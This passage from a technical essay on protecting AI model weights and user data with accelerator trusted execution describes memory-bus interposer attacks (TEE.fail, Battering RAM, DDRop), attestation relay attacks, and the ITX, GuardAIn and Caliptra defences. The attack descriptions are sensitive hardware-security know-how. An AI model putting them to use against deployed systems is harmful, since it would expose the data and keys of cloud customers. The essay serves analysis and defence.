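NVIDIA's keys stayed secret, and its GPU produced an accurate report. Tying a report more closely to a particular chip would make this kind of substitution harder, as the next section explains, but it would not protect notes that still pass through a broken CPU TEE as plain text.

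The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

### Other attacks on the memory bus

Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory came out a few weeks before TEE.fail, and one more on DDR5 followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Cost of equipment | Systems broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
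| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

WireTap came from the same group as TEE.fail and used the same principle. It took under 45 minutes to obtain a key that could forge SGX reports.

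Battering RAM's interposer changes what the processor reads by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor does not guard. SecurityWeek puts the interposer's cost at $50 and notes that the same researchers had earlier broken AMD's protections with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD check for duplicate addresses when a server starts, but the interposer can create them later. The researchers blamed designs that leave out "cryptographic freshness checks in favor of larger protected memory sizes" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

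Freshness means that the processor can tell whether the data it reads is the latest version. Without it, the processor can accept old encrypted data, because that data still decrypts correctly. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that drops selected writes, so the CPU keeps using the old data. On TDX, they used this to overwrite the launch measurement, the record of what software a virtual machine started with. A virtual machine with a back door could then obtain a valid report that described it as trusted software. Intel's own firmware signs the false record, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a signing key. TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks would stop the attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the record of the attacker's own virtual machine.

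Stronger encryption would prevent much of this, but it cannot be added to existing processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

### The vendors' threat model

Intel and AMD both responded that physical attacks such as TEE.fail are outside the scope of what their products promise. Intel said the research did not change its earlier statement on such attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company therefore plans no mitigations. Both had responded the same way to WireTap and Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

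Schneier, a security researcher, objected that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves should protect against. The vendors published the exclusion well before these attacks, so they have not broken a promise. But the main selling point of confidential computing is that customers need not trust the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the servers. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, suggested that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could install such a device. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that tampering could also happen during delivery.

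How much this matters depends on where the server is. The Ritual essay points out that large data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, and that installing an interposer unnoticed would probably involve several people. It considers a secret legal demand to the provider a more likely route for a government. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing, as saying that removing the host from the trust boundary is the wrong aim. She says that "no security layer has ever been bulletproof" and that the technology is useful because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

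A CPU TEE in a well-guarded building may be good enough for a hospital mainly worried about remote intruders. It is a poor match for the draft SL5 standard, whose threat model includes physical intrusion by state agencies.

Some developers have responded by trying to prove where a server is. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for the CPU's unique identity number, and a customer compares the certified number with the one in the attestation evidence. The check takes about five milliseconds. However, the scheme relies on the organisation to keep attackers away from its servers, so the customer once again has to trust the organisation's guards and staff.

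The vendors' exclusion does not cover the six software attacks, and AMD has issued or promised fixes for most of them, but patches take time to arrive. The Hacker News reported on its *Confidential Computing* page in November 2026 that AMD's fixes for Mior and SKYFALL were dated 12 August. Server makers were due to receive firmware with the SKYFALL fix in November and the Mior fix in December, and customers would then have to install it. By that time the researchers had published both attacks.

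### The argument for fewer trusted parts

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "economy of mechanism" in their principles for designing secure systems, meaning that a protection mechanism should be as small and simple as possible. Their reason was that security flaws do not show up in normal use. A program that would open its files to an intruder seems to work perfectly until an intruder tries. Designers therefore have to find such flaws by inspection, and people can inspect only a limited amount thoroughly. The StackWarp flaw, for example, lasted through five generations of AMD's processors while ordinary software ran on them without trouble.

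Confidential computing already applies the principle of trusting fewer parts. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, its aim is to reduce the TCB to the protected software and the hardware it runs on, leaving out the boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor. Removing the CPU's TEE and the virtual machine from the TCB as well extends the same reasoning.

A toy calculation shows the possible gain. Suppose that a system depends on six components: the CPU, its firmware, the virtual machine's operating system, the accelerator's driver, the AI framework and the accelerator. Assume that each has a 5% chance of compromise over some period, that the six are independent, and that an attacker who compromises any one of them gets the data. All six must hold for the data to stay safe, and the chance of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself six times, or about 73.5%. The overall chance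 of compromise is therefore:

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶ ≈ 26.5%

If the data depends on the accelerator alone, the chance is 5%. Leaving out five components has cut the risk by about four-fifths.

### Testing the calculation

The 5% figure is invented, and we cannot derive a real one from counts of published flaws. Researchers have been attacking CPU TEEs for much longer than accelerator TEEs, so a shorter list of known accelerator flaws may only mean that fewer people have looked for them. The number of components also depends partly on how we choose to count them. If we count the accelerator's hardware and firmware separately, each with a 5% risk, the accelerator alone has a 9.75% risk.

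Components don't always fail independently, and assuming they do exaggerates the gain from trusting fewer of them. SGX and TDX are separate products, but both depended on one Intel program, and one stolen key was enough to forge reports for either. FABRICKED also defeats both AMD's memory protection and its attestation. Components from one manufacturer may share code, engineers and signing keys, and the same intruder could reach several of them.

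Suppose there is a 3% chance that a common cause compromises all six components at once, and that separate causes bring each component's total risk to 5%. The overall risk then falls from 26.5% to 14.4%. If the six components always failed together, the overall risk would be 5%, and removing five of them would not reduce it.

The calculation also assumes that the accelerator stays as safe as before. In practice it has to take over work that the host used to do, such as checking commands, controlling access to its own memory and managing the customers' keys. GuardAIn needed new firmware for this and ITX needed new hardware, and either could contain new flaws. Excluding the host is worthwhile only while the accelerator's own risk, with these additions, stays below the total risk of the old system. That limit depends heavily on the assumptions:

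| Assumption about the six components | Overall risk, and so the limit for the accelerator alone |
|---|---|
| Each has a 5% risk, all independent | 26.5% |
| Each has a 5% risk, including a 3% common cause | 14.4% |
| The accelerator has a 5% risk and the other five have 1% each, all independent | 9.7% |
| Each has a 5% risk and they always fail together | 5% |

If the new duties raised the accelerator's risk to 15%, excluding the host would still help in the first case but make things worse in the other three. The argument for a smaller TCB is therefore strongest where the host's components are weak and fail for separate reasons. The record of CPU TEEs is stronger evidence that these components are weak than that they fail for separate reasons.

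Having fewer components also helps only when each one could break the guarantee alone. If an attacker had to defeat two independent protections, each with a 5% chance of failure, the risk would be 0.25%, and removing one would raise it to 5%. In NVIDIA's mode, breaking the CPU's TEE is enough to get the data, so the TEE is not an extra barrier. It could become one if the accelerator protected the data without relying on the TEE. An operator could then run the untrusted driver inside a confidential virtual machine, and an attacker coming through the host would have to break the CPU's protection before starting on the accelerator's.

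AMD's secure processor shows the limits of keeping a security component small. AMD separated it from the main cores and gave it a short list of security duties, much as economy of mechanism recommends. Yet FABRICKED, BREAKFAST, Mior and the attack on EPYC Milan all went through it. In the first three, the host could change the route between the secure processor and the memory it was supposed to protect. An accelerator that accepts its memory map or start-up settings from the host without checking them could fail in the same way, however little firmware it runs.

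## Proving which chip and firmware are running

The hospital and the AI company never physically handle the accelerator. They receive only messages that pass through the host, which can read, change, delay or invent any of them. Attestation still lets them check the chip, as long as it holds a secret that the host cannot access.

### From a hidden secret to a signed report

The secret is a long random number that the chip stores during manufacture, usually in fuses or in memory that it then locks. It can be read only by the root of trust, a small hardware block with its own start-up code, which nobody can change after manufacture.

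In measured boot, the first code to run when the chip starts computes a hash of the next piece of firmware, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the firmware changes. It records the hash before that firmware runs, and that firmware then does the same for the piece after it. Chips commonly combine this with secure boot, in which each stage also checks the manufacturer's signature on the next and stops if the signature is wrong, which keeps out firmware the manufacturer never approved. The hashes recorded by measured boot let outsiders find out which approved version is running.

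Under an industry standard called DICE, the hash also determines the chip's keys:

stage secret = KDF(device secret, hash of the firmware)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way calculation. The start-up code erases the device secret from working memory and passes on only the stage secret, which the chip uses to make a signing key. Altered firmware receives a different stage secret, so it cannot sign with the genuine firmware's key.

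Certificates let outsiders recognise these keys. During manufacture, the maker signs a certificate for the chip's public key. The chip uses the matching private key to sign a certificate for the next key, and includes the hash of the corresponding firmware. The hospital already has the maker's public key, so it can check each certificate in turn, up to the one for the key that signs reports.

The hospital then sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The chip returns a signed report containing the challenge, the firmware hashes and its security settings. Without the challenge, the host could replay a report it recorded before someone changed the firmware.

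### How a host can borrow another chip's report

Suppose an attacker controls an ordinary server and can also send messages to a genuine accelerator elsewhere. A hospital sends the challenge 7391 to the server, thinking it is the accelerator. The server forwards the challenge to the accelerator, which signs an accurate report, and the server returns that report to the hospital. The signature, hashes and challenge are all correct, even though the hospital is communicating with the attacker's server.

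If the hospital now agrees an encryption key with whatever is at the other end of the connection, that will be the server. The attacker can then read the notes, forward them to the accelerator and return a correct summary, so the hospital notices nothing. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

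The fix is to put the accelerator's share of the key exchange inside the signed report. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, each side picks a secret number and sends a share calculated from it. In a toy version, the share is the remainder when 5 raised to the power of the secret number is divided by 23.

| Machine | Secret number | Share it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 9 | 11 |
| Accelerator | 15 | 19 |
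| Attacker's server | 13 | 21 |

Each side raises the other's share to the power of its own secret number and again keeps the remainder. If the hospital accepts the server's share, it computes 21⁹ mod 23 = 17. The server computes 11¹³ mod 23, which is also 17, so it can decrypt the notes.

If the report contains the accelerator's share, 19, the hospital computes 19⁹ mod 23 = 10. The accelerator computes 11¹⁵ mod 23 and also gets 10. The server has seen 11 and 19 but knows neither secret number, and it cannot replace 19 with 21 without invalidating the signature, so it can forward messages but not read them. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to find the secrets by trial.

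The key share should be new for each session, but some designs for confidential virtual machines put a long-lived key in the attestation report instead. Gu, Chen and colleagues show that an attacker who steals such a key can use it on ordinary equipment for as long as reports endorse it. Their system, TLSLatch, attests the key share that a server generates for the current web connection and withholds the client's data until the check succeeds.

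TEE.fail showed that an attacker can borrow another GPU's report because, in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the customer's connection ends in the virtual machine and not in the GPU. If the connection ends in the accelerator and the report contains the accelerator's share of the key exchange, an attacker can't use another chip's report.

A fresh share does not guarantee that the hospital has reached the chip it intended. Sakurai describes diversion attacks, in which the host steers a connection to a different machine with identical firmware. If the attacker has already broken into that machine's chip, for example in a laboratory, the hospital would agree a key with a compromised accelerator that passes every check. The hospital can reduce this risk by accepting only chips whose identities are on a list.

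### ITX's Confidential Compute Unit

ITX's root of trust is a separate chip, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) used an off-the-shelf STMicroelectronics microcontroller as the CCU, on a board with two IPUs. The CCU reaches the IPUs through a second microcontroller, the IPU Control Unit, which starts them and monitors their power supply. A dedicated pin carries security alarms from the IPUs to the CCU. The reset lines are joined in hardware, so an attacker cannot restart the IPUs without also restarting the CCU.

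The prototype's main physical weakness is that the CCU is a separate chip from the IPUs. Someone with probes on the wires between the chips could read the keys on their way to the IPUs, or change the hash of the control unit's firmware before it reaches the CCU. The researchers propose moving the root of trust onto the IPU in a later generation.

The CCU generates its own device secret. The first time it starts, its primary bootloader, which is in one-time programmable memory, draws a random number, stores it and permanently blocks all other firmware from reading it. Not even the manufacturer learns the number. On later starts, the primary bootloader checks and runs a secondary bootloader, which runs the confidential compute engine, the firmware that manages protected jobs. The CCU derives three keys along the way:

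| Key | Derived from | Changes when |
|---|---|---|
| Card identity key | Device secret | Never |
| Platform identity key | Device secret and hash of the secondary bootloader | The secondary bootloader changes |
| Attestation key | The same, plus the hash of the compute engine | Either piece of firmware changes |

Graphcore would certify the first two keys during manufacture. The CCU also issues certificates. Its certificate for the platform key contains the hashes of the secondary bootloader and the control unit's firmware, and its certificate for the attestation key contains the hash of the compute engine. The hospital can therefore identify the version of every updatable layer from the certificates.

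At the start of a job, the CCU puts the IPUs into a protected mode, clears their memory, measures their settings and generates a fresh key share. Its report covers all of this, along with the job's manifest, the certificates of everyone taking part, and a list of who supplies each input and who may receive the finished model, so a hospital contributing training data can see who else is involved before it releases anything.

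Each participant then computes a key for sending its secrets to the CCU:

w = KDF(x·Y, salt = X‖Y‖M)

Here x is the participant's secret number, X and Y are the participant's and the CCU's shares, M is the manifest, and ‖ means "joined to". The CCU obtains the same w from its own secret number and X. Because M goes into the calculation, a key agreed for one job will not work for another. The design calls for the IPU to hash the program it has loaded and compare the result with the manifest, but the prototype left out this check.

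### A factory that may be hostile

Vaswani and colleagues trust the chip's designers but assume that attackers control manufacturing and assembly once the design is final. They outline a production process to counter these attackers, though the prototype did not use it.

Graphcore would encrypt the CCU's firmware and give the factory the key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The module would pass the firmware key to each CCU in a form that only that CCU can decrypt. This would keep the firmware secret, but someone at the factory could still replace a finished CCU with one containing malicious firmware.

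To catch a swap, Graphcore would hide a secret in the primary bootloader of each batch and derive a signing key from it. After assembly, a tester would send the board a fresh challenge. The bootloader would return the challenge in a signed statement, along with requests to certify the card and platform keys. Graphcore would issue the certificates only if the signature and the challenge were correct. The certificate for the batch's signing key would expire on the batch's production date, which limits how long a leaked secret is useful. Until then, anyone who extracted the secret from one CCU could make fake CCUs pass the test.

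### Updating firmware without recertifying the chip

A new secondary bootloader changes the platform key, so Graphcore's certificate for the old key no longer applies. Graphcore cannot calculate the new key because it never knew the device secret. It could collect a new certificate request from every board, but it would then have to verify that each request came from a real board in a data centre.

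ITX avoids this by relying on the card identity key, which stays the same. The CCU uses that key to sign a certificate for the new platform key. A separate update certificate for all boards lists the hash of the approved new bootloader. The hospital checks that Graphcore certified the card key, that the card key certified the new platform key, and that the bootloader's hash matches the update certificate. Changing only the compute engine is simpler, since the existing platform key can certify the new attestation key.

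Vaswani and colleagues say in their main text that the manufacturer issues update certificates, but in their appendix they say the cloud provider does. If the cloud provider issues them, it could keep approving an old firmware version with a known flaw. It could not approve malicious firmware of its own, because the CCU runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

Another gap in the scheme is that the secondary bootloader handles the card key. A malicious one could certify a platform key under a false hash, but the manufacturer would first have to sign that bootloader. The researchers describe a stronger version in which the primary bootloader never hands over the card key. They left it out of the prototype to keep the primary bootloader simple, since nobody can correct that code after manufacture.

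### GuardAIn's security module and its two keys

GuardAIn's root of trust is a hardware security module on the NPU chip, so an attacker has no wires on a board to probe. Huawei programs the root key into fuses during manufacture. Customers therefore have to trust Huawei not to have kept a copy, whereas the CCU's secret never leaves the CCU.

For each session, the module derives temporary keys from the root key and the firmware measurement. The model owner and the data owner then carry out separate Diffie–Hellman exchanges with the NPU, which sends its signed firmware version during each exchange. Each owner ends up with a different key, which the other cannot obtain, and the module stores both keys on the chip. If one party owns both the model and the data, a single key is enough.

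Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud provider has a public key infrastructure, the system of certificates that the other parties use to authenticate the NPU. This fits poorly with their threat model, in which the cloud provider is an attacker. A provider that controlled the certificates could issue one to a program imitating an NPU. The hospital instead needs a chain of certificates that leads to Huawei. The prototype's model server used a secret negotiated with the NPU in advance, so there is less evidence for this part of GuardAIn than for its memory protection.

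### Caliptra and the limits of an open design

Roots of trust are often proprietary, so customers cannot inspect them. Caliptra is an open design that manufacturers can build into data-centre chips, including accelerators. Microsoft started it with AMD, Google and NVIDIA in 2022. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, publishes its circuit design and firmware.

Caliptra also uses DICE but adds an identity that the chip's owner can renew. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification provides two 16-byte fuse slots, which the owner can fill with random data when the chip arrives. The chip mixes this data with its device secret to create a new identity key, so someone who copied the device secret in the factory cannot calculate the new key. The owner must still prevent that attacker from intercepting the first registration, because a stolen device secret is enough to forge it.

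Anyone can check Caliptra's published design for mistakes. NCC Group (2023) assessed it for Microsoft, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists audits of the circuits, the permanent start-up code and the firmware. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to review Caliptra and two other open root-of-trust projects. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime firmware.

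Some of these bugs are missing safeguards that would matter only in combination with another attack, and a bug could be counted without a working attack on a real chip. But when the researchers repeated the search five times with one model, 16 of 25 issues appeared in only one run, so more bugs probably remain, and attackers can search the same public code with the same kinds of tools. Manufacturers can patch runtime firmware, but flaws in the start-up code or the circuits last as long as the chip.

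Inspecting Caliptra's design cannot show that a particular chip matches it. CHIPS Alliance leaves the foundry's work, the physical protections and the security of the factory to the manufacturer. Caliptra also depends on the chip around it. In one of its two modes, the rest of the chip measures its own firmware and sends Caliptra the results. The specification's table of threats includes false measurements but lists no mitigation for them.

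According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, switching a chip to debug mode makes the hardware erase the device secrets and replace them with known test values. A chip in debug mode therefore cannot sign as a production chip.

### Old firmware and stolen keys

A manufacturer's signature on firmware stays valid after someone discovers a flaw in it, so a hostile host can try to install the old version. With ITX and GuardAIn, the old firmware would run, but the report would show the old version and the hospital could refuse to send data. Caliptra can prevent the old firmware from running. Each release has a security version number, and the chip will not start firmware whose number is below a counter in its fuses. The counter can only go up. Manufacturers can turn this protection off, but the chip's certificate shows whether they have.

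Blocking old firmware is safer than only reporting it, because flawed firmware may expose secrets that also protect newer versions. Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's secure processor worked this way. DICE is meant to prevent such attacks by hiding the device secret before any updatable firmware runs. This works only if the permanent start-up code has no flaws.

A chip may also have run bad firmware earlier the same day. Caliptra can change its firmware without restarting, so it keeps a cumulative record as well as the current hash:

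new record = hash(old record ‖ hash of the new firmware)

A chip that went from version A to B to C has a different record from one that went straight from A to C. If B turns out to be malicious, the hospital can reject the first chip even though both now run C. Version B could not have erased the evidence, since firmware can add to the record but not reset it.

If someone steals a key, as happened to Intel's in TEE.fail, the maker has to revoke it and the hospital has to learn that it was revoked. The hospital should not rely on the host for this, since the host could block the notice. Caliptra can mark a compromised firmware-signing key as revoked in its fuses and switch to a spare.

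The maker's keys are the hardest to replace. A thief with the firmware signing key could get malicious firmware to run, but its hash would not match any version the hospital accepts. A thief with the certificate authority's key, or a maker acting under government orders, could certify a program that imitates a chip and reports whatever hashes the hospital expects.

Caliptra reduces this dependence by letting the chip's owner sign the firmware alongside the manufacturer and certify the chip's identity. This helps an AI company that buys its own accelerators. It does little for the hospital, because the cloud provider owns the accelerators and is one of the parties the hospital is trying not to trust.

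### Signatures that resist quantum computers

The signatures and key exchanges described so far mostly rely on elliptic curves or related mathematics, which a large enough quantum computer could break. An attacker could then work out a maker's private signing key from its public key. Signatures are safe until such a computer exists, but today's chips may still be in use by then, and their start-up code cannot be changed to support a new signature method. Replacing the key exchanges is more urgent, because an attacker can record encrypted weights today and decrypt them later. This risk applies to ITX, which uses an elliptic-curve exchange.

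The first version of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification excluded quantum attacks from its threat model. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, added ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method, and version 2.1 added ML-KEM, a method for agreeing keys, a year later. Caliptra's certificates now include an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature, so a forger has to defeat both if the hospital checks both. The extra storage and chip area are modest. An ML-DSA public key takes 2,592 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve key, and CHIPS Alliance estimates that the circuit for both new methods takes about 0.11 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre chip.

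New circuits can also leak secrets in new ways. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) describes outside analyses, one based on power measurements, that reported weaknesses in the first release of this circuit. Designers can hide a secret from such measurements by splitting it into random parts, a technique called masking. According to *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026), the circuit masks only the first layer of one central calculation, then recombines the parts and relies on shuffling the order of the remaining steps to protect them.

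ML-DSA and ML-KEM both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, so a single mathematical advance could weaken both. Manufacturers can sign Caliptra's firmware with LMS, a post-quantum method based on hashes, instead of ML-DSA, but Caliptra's identity certificates have no such fallback.

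## Encrypting data up to the chip and locking the host out of its memory

Once the hospital and the AI company have agreed on keys with the accelerator, they can send it the encrypted notes and weights. ITX and GuardAIn both lock the host out of the accelerator's memory before any plaintext appears there. ITX uses circuits in the chip, while GuardAIn uses new firmware on an existing chip.

### Six steps in a fixed order

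Under GuardAIn, a request goes through six steps:

1. The host copies the encrypted weights and notes into the accelerator's memory.
2. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory.
3. The accelerator checks the authentication tags and decrypts the contents.
4. The accelerator runs the model.
5. The accelerator encrypts the summary with the hospital's key.
6. The accelerator gives the host access to the encrypted summary.

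A hostile host can act at any moment, including the microseconds between two steps, so each step has to finish before the next begins. Swapping neighbouring steps has these effects:

| Steps swapped | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The host cannot deliver anything. The request fails, but nothing leaks. |
| 2 and 3 | The host can copy the decrypted weights and notes, or change them after the accelerator has checked the tags. |
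| 3 and 4 | The accelerator computes on encrypted data and produces nonsense. It would also run an operator that the host had planted, because it has not yet checked any tags. |
| 4 and 5 | The accelerator encrypts an empty output region, then writes the summary there as plain text. The host reads it in step 6. |
| 5 and 6 | The host can read the summary, or replace it before encryption. The hospital would then receive a forged summary with a valid tag. |

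Swapping any two steps that are further apart also reverses at least one of these neighbouring pairs, so it causes at least one of the same failures.

The host needs the input region back before it can load the next request, but that region still contains the patient's notes. GuardAIn overwrites them with zeros before it returns the region. The weights stay decrypted and locked across requests, and GuardAIn erases them when the session ends.

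The Ascend 910A's SMMU caches recently used table entries, so the host loses access in step 2 only when the chip has cleared both the table and the cache. *PiBooster* (2019), a paper on memory management for virtual machines, explains that a hypervisor must flush this type of cache whenever it changes a device's permissions, because the device could otherwise keep writing through an out-of-date entry. A write that the host sent before the lock could also arrive after it, so ITX waits until no reads or writes are outstanding before it locks the chip.

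The host can also interrupt the accelerator partway through the sequence. GuardAIn's scheduler does not start decrypting until the chip's memory manager confirms that the host has lost access, and it abandons the request if the removal fails. It restores access only after its own records show that the result was successfully encrypted. An interruption can therefore delay the summary but does not expose it.

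### How ITX locks the chip

ITX reverses the first two steps, which is safe because the IPU fetches its own data from the host's memory, so the host never needs to write into the chip.

An IPU contains 1,472 small processors called tiles, each with its own memory, for a total of about 900 megabytes. In normal operation, the host can reach this memory and the chip's configuration registers over the PCIe bus. When a protected job starts, the CCU (the separate security chip on the board) sets a register that puts the IPU into what Vaswani and colleagues call trusted mode. From then on, only the CCU and the board's control unit can reach the tiles' memory or the registers. The CCU then clears the memory. If it did this before locking the host out, the host could write to the memory between the two steps.

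The host cannot turn trusted mode off; only a chip reset ends it. A normal reset leaves the contents of the tiles' memory in place, so a host could reset the chip in the middle of a job and read what remained. ITX changes the reset so that the memory is cleared before the host's connection is restored.

After the lock, the CCU loads the decryption keys and places a small loading program on every tile. The tiles then request their parts of the encrypted model from the host's memory. Everything they receive passes through encryption engines between the PCIe bus and the tiles, so the data is decrypted only inside the locked chip. The same kind of engine encrypts results before they reach the bus.

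The IPU has two engines that decrypt incoming data and two that encrypt outgoing data. Each handles 16 gigabytes per second, so together they handle 32 in each direction at once. This is what Vaswani and colleagues mean by "32 GB/s bidirectional". It is the full speed of the card's PCIe connection, so the engines don't slow the connection down.

Each engine holds up to 16 keys, so the AI company's program and the hospital's data can be encrypted with different keys that neither party shares with the other. If a job needs more than 16, the compiler adds pauses in which the CCU replaces keys. The untrusted software on the host requests these replacements, but if it requests the wrong one, the next block fails to decrypt.

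### Detecting replayed and reordered data

ITX divides data into frames of up to 1,024 bytes. Each frame begins with a 16-byte initialisation vector (IV) and ends with a 16-byte authentication tag. The IV is a number that AES-GCM combines with the key so that identical data looks different each time it is encrypted. The engine checks the tag, which proves that the frame is genuine but not that it is the frame the tile requested.

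ITX therefore also uses the IV as a label. For a piece of the program, the IV contains the IPU number, the tile number, and the frame's position in the sequence. For data, it identifies the stream, such as the hospital's images, and the position within that stream.

Suppose a tile has loaded frame 7 of its program and requests frame 8, but the host sends frame 7 again. The tag is valid, so the engine decrypts the frame and passes it on. The tile then compares the frame's label with the expected one, finds 7 instead of 8, and sends an alarm to the CCU, which can end the job and erase the memory. The same check detects a frame meant for another tile.

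This protection adds little overhead because ITX's compiler plans every transfer in advance. A tile can calculate the next label, so ITX avoids the stored counters whose overhead Intel found too high for its server chips.

The labels work only if no two different frames share both a key and an IV. In AES-GCM, repeating that pair lets an attacker learn about the contents of both frames and forge tags. The compiler prevents repeats within a job, but a data owner who changes the data in a stream must also change the key.

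ITX also does not guarantee that a job resumes from its latest saved state. During training, the IPU periodically writes an encrypted checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, to the host. The host cannot alter a checkpoint, but it might supply an older one after a failure. Preventing this would require storage that the host cannot roll back, which the researchers left for other work.

### What ITX costs

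Vaswani and colleagues report that ITX adds less than 5% overhead and runs up to 17 times as fast as a system protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. They measured this by training three sizes of ResNet, an image-recognition network, on 50,000 small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. The speeds are in images per second:

| Model | IPU, unprotected | IPU with ITX | Extra time with ITX | AMD CPU with SEV-SNP | ITX compared with AMD |
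|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% | 1,276 | 13.6 times as fast |
| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% | 446 | 17.3 times as fast |
| ResNet-110 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% | 212 | 13.4 times as fast |

The two headline figures come from different models. The overhead was below 5% only for ResNet-110, and the 17-fold gain was for ResNet-56, where the overhead was 14%.

The percentages vary so much because most of the added time is fixed. ITX added 34 seconds to the training of ResNet-110, raising it from 1,089 seconds to 1,123. Judging by the speeds in the table, it also added about 34 seconds to ResNet-20, which otherwise needed only 58, and about 26 seconds to ResNet-56. Nearly all of the added time went to creating, starting and closing the protected job. Encrypting data while the model trained accounted for only 4% of it.

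In their earlier paper, Vaswani and colleagues attributed the slow start to how the prototype's firmware programmed the engines, and said they could easily improve it. A half-minute delay hardly matters to a training run that lasts weeks, but it would matter to a service that starts a new job every few minutes.

The comparison with AMD mainly reflects the difference between an accelerator and a CPU. The AMD system was a virtual machine with 48 processor cores and no accelerator, and the IPU was 12 to 20 times as fast even when neither was protected. The result was relevant in 2020, when Graphcore made the board and a customer who wanted confidential computing had to train on a CPU, but it does not show how ITX compares with a confidential GPU.

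All the ITX measurements come from one IPU on a development board, which Vaswani and colleagues ran at 900 megahertz, although the chip could reach 1,400. At full speed, training would take less time but set-up might not, so the percentages could rise. The prototype could not resume from a checkpoint, and the researchers did not test a language model on it.

### The same lock in firmware

Huawei designed the Ascend 910A before its researchers developed GuardAIn, so they could not add encryption engines to the chip's PCIe connection. But the chip has four general-purpose Arm cores alongside the 32 cores that do the neural network arithmetic. Dhar and colleagues ran AES-GCM on the Arm cores, which have built-in instructions for AES. Their encryption program is part of the firmware that Huawei signs, so neither the host nor the AI company can replace it. The program decrypts the weights in place,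 so it needs no extra memory.

The lock begins when the host calls executeModel. The scheduler intercepts the call and has the chip's memory manager delete the SMMU entries through which the host could reach the weights, the notes and the working space. The host also loses access to the task queue, so it can no longer change the list of operators. The scheduler then checks the tasks, as the next section describes, and the chip decrypts nothing until this check is finished.

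Two further rules prevent the host from getting around the lock. The first is that an output region may not overlap memory already in use. Suppose the weights occupy addresses 1000 to 1999, and the host asks the NPU to put its answer at 1500 to 1599. At the end of the request, the NPU would encrypt that region with the data owner's key and release it. Any part of the region that the answer didn't overwrite would still contain weights. An honest hospital would only receive a strange answer, but a data owner working with the cloud provider could decrypt the weights and repeat the request at other addresses to get more. To prevent this, the memory manager keeps a list of every allocated region and the direction in which data may move, and refuses the host's request.

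Under the second rule, only the scheduler can call the functions that add, remove or restore SMMU entries. The host can queue tasks, but no task directly restores the host's access. The scheduler restores it only after the chip has encrypted the result.

GuardAIn's lock depends on more software than ITX's. ITX's trusted mode is a hardware state that lasts until a reset, but GuardAIn's memory manager runs on a control processor that also runs a small version of Linux and handles every command from the host. If a flaw in that software let an attacker on the host run code on the control processor, the attacker could restore the SMMU entries while the weights were in plain text. Dhar and colleagues argue informally that their rules cover the attacks they list, but they have not released the code, so outsiders cannot test it.

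They also do not describe a check on the order of requests like the one ITX's labels provide. Each message has a tag, and each session has new keys, so the host cannot reuse notes from last week. Within one session, though, it might be able to resubmit an earlier prompt and pass off the result as the answer to the latest one. The hospital's browser could guard against this by numbering each request, if the NPU returned the number with the answer.

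GuardAIn also lets only one data owner use each NPU at a time. If two customers shared the chip, the AI company could supply an operator that copied one customer's data into the other's output. Commercial services often process many customers' requests together to make better use of each chip, which a provider using GuardAIn could not do. The reviewers who accepted the paper called the lack of sharing a significant drawback for cloud computing.

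### What GuardAIn costs

The four Arm cores encrypt or decrypt up to 6.1 gigabytes per second when they receive data in 1-kilobyte pieces. With larger pieces, the cores compete for their shared cache, and the speed falls to about 1.6 gigabytes per second. GuardAIn therefore always uses 1-kilobyte pieces. Its 128-bit keys take less computation per block than the 256-bit keys ITX uses.

Locking also takes time because the SMMU records memory in units called pages, and the prototype needs 2.47 microseconds to remove or restore each 4-kilobyte page. Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, fills more than 3 million such pages, and Dhar and colleagues report that mapping them takes about 7 seconds. With 1-gigabyte pages, the model needs only 14, at about 15 microseconds each, which reduces the delay to about 0.2 milliseconds.

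The chip decrypts and locks the weights only when it loads a model. For GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights, this added about 0.17 seconds, or 50% to 71% of the normal loading time, which varied. The added time was longer for larger Llama models.

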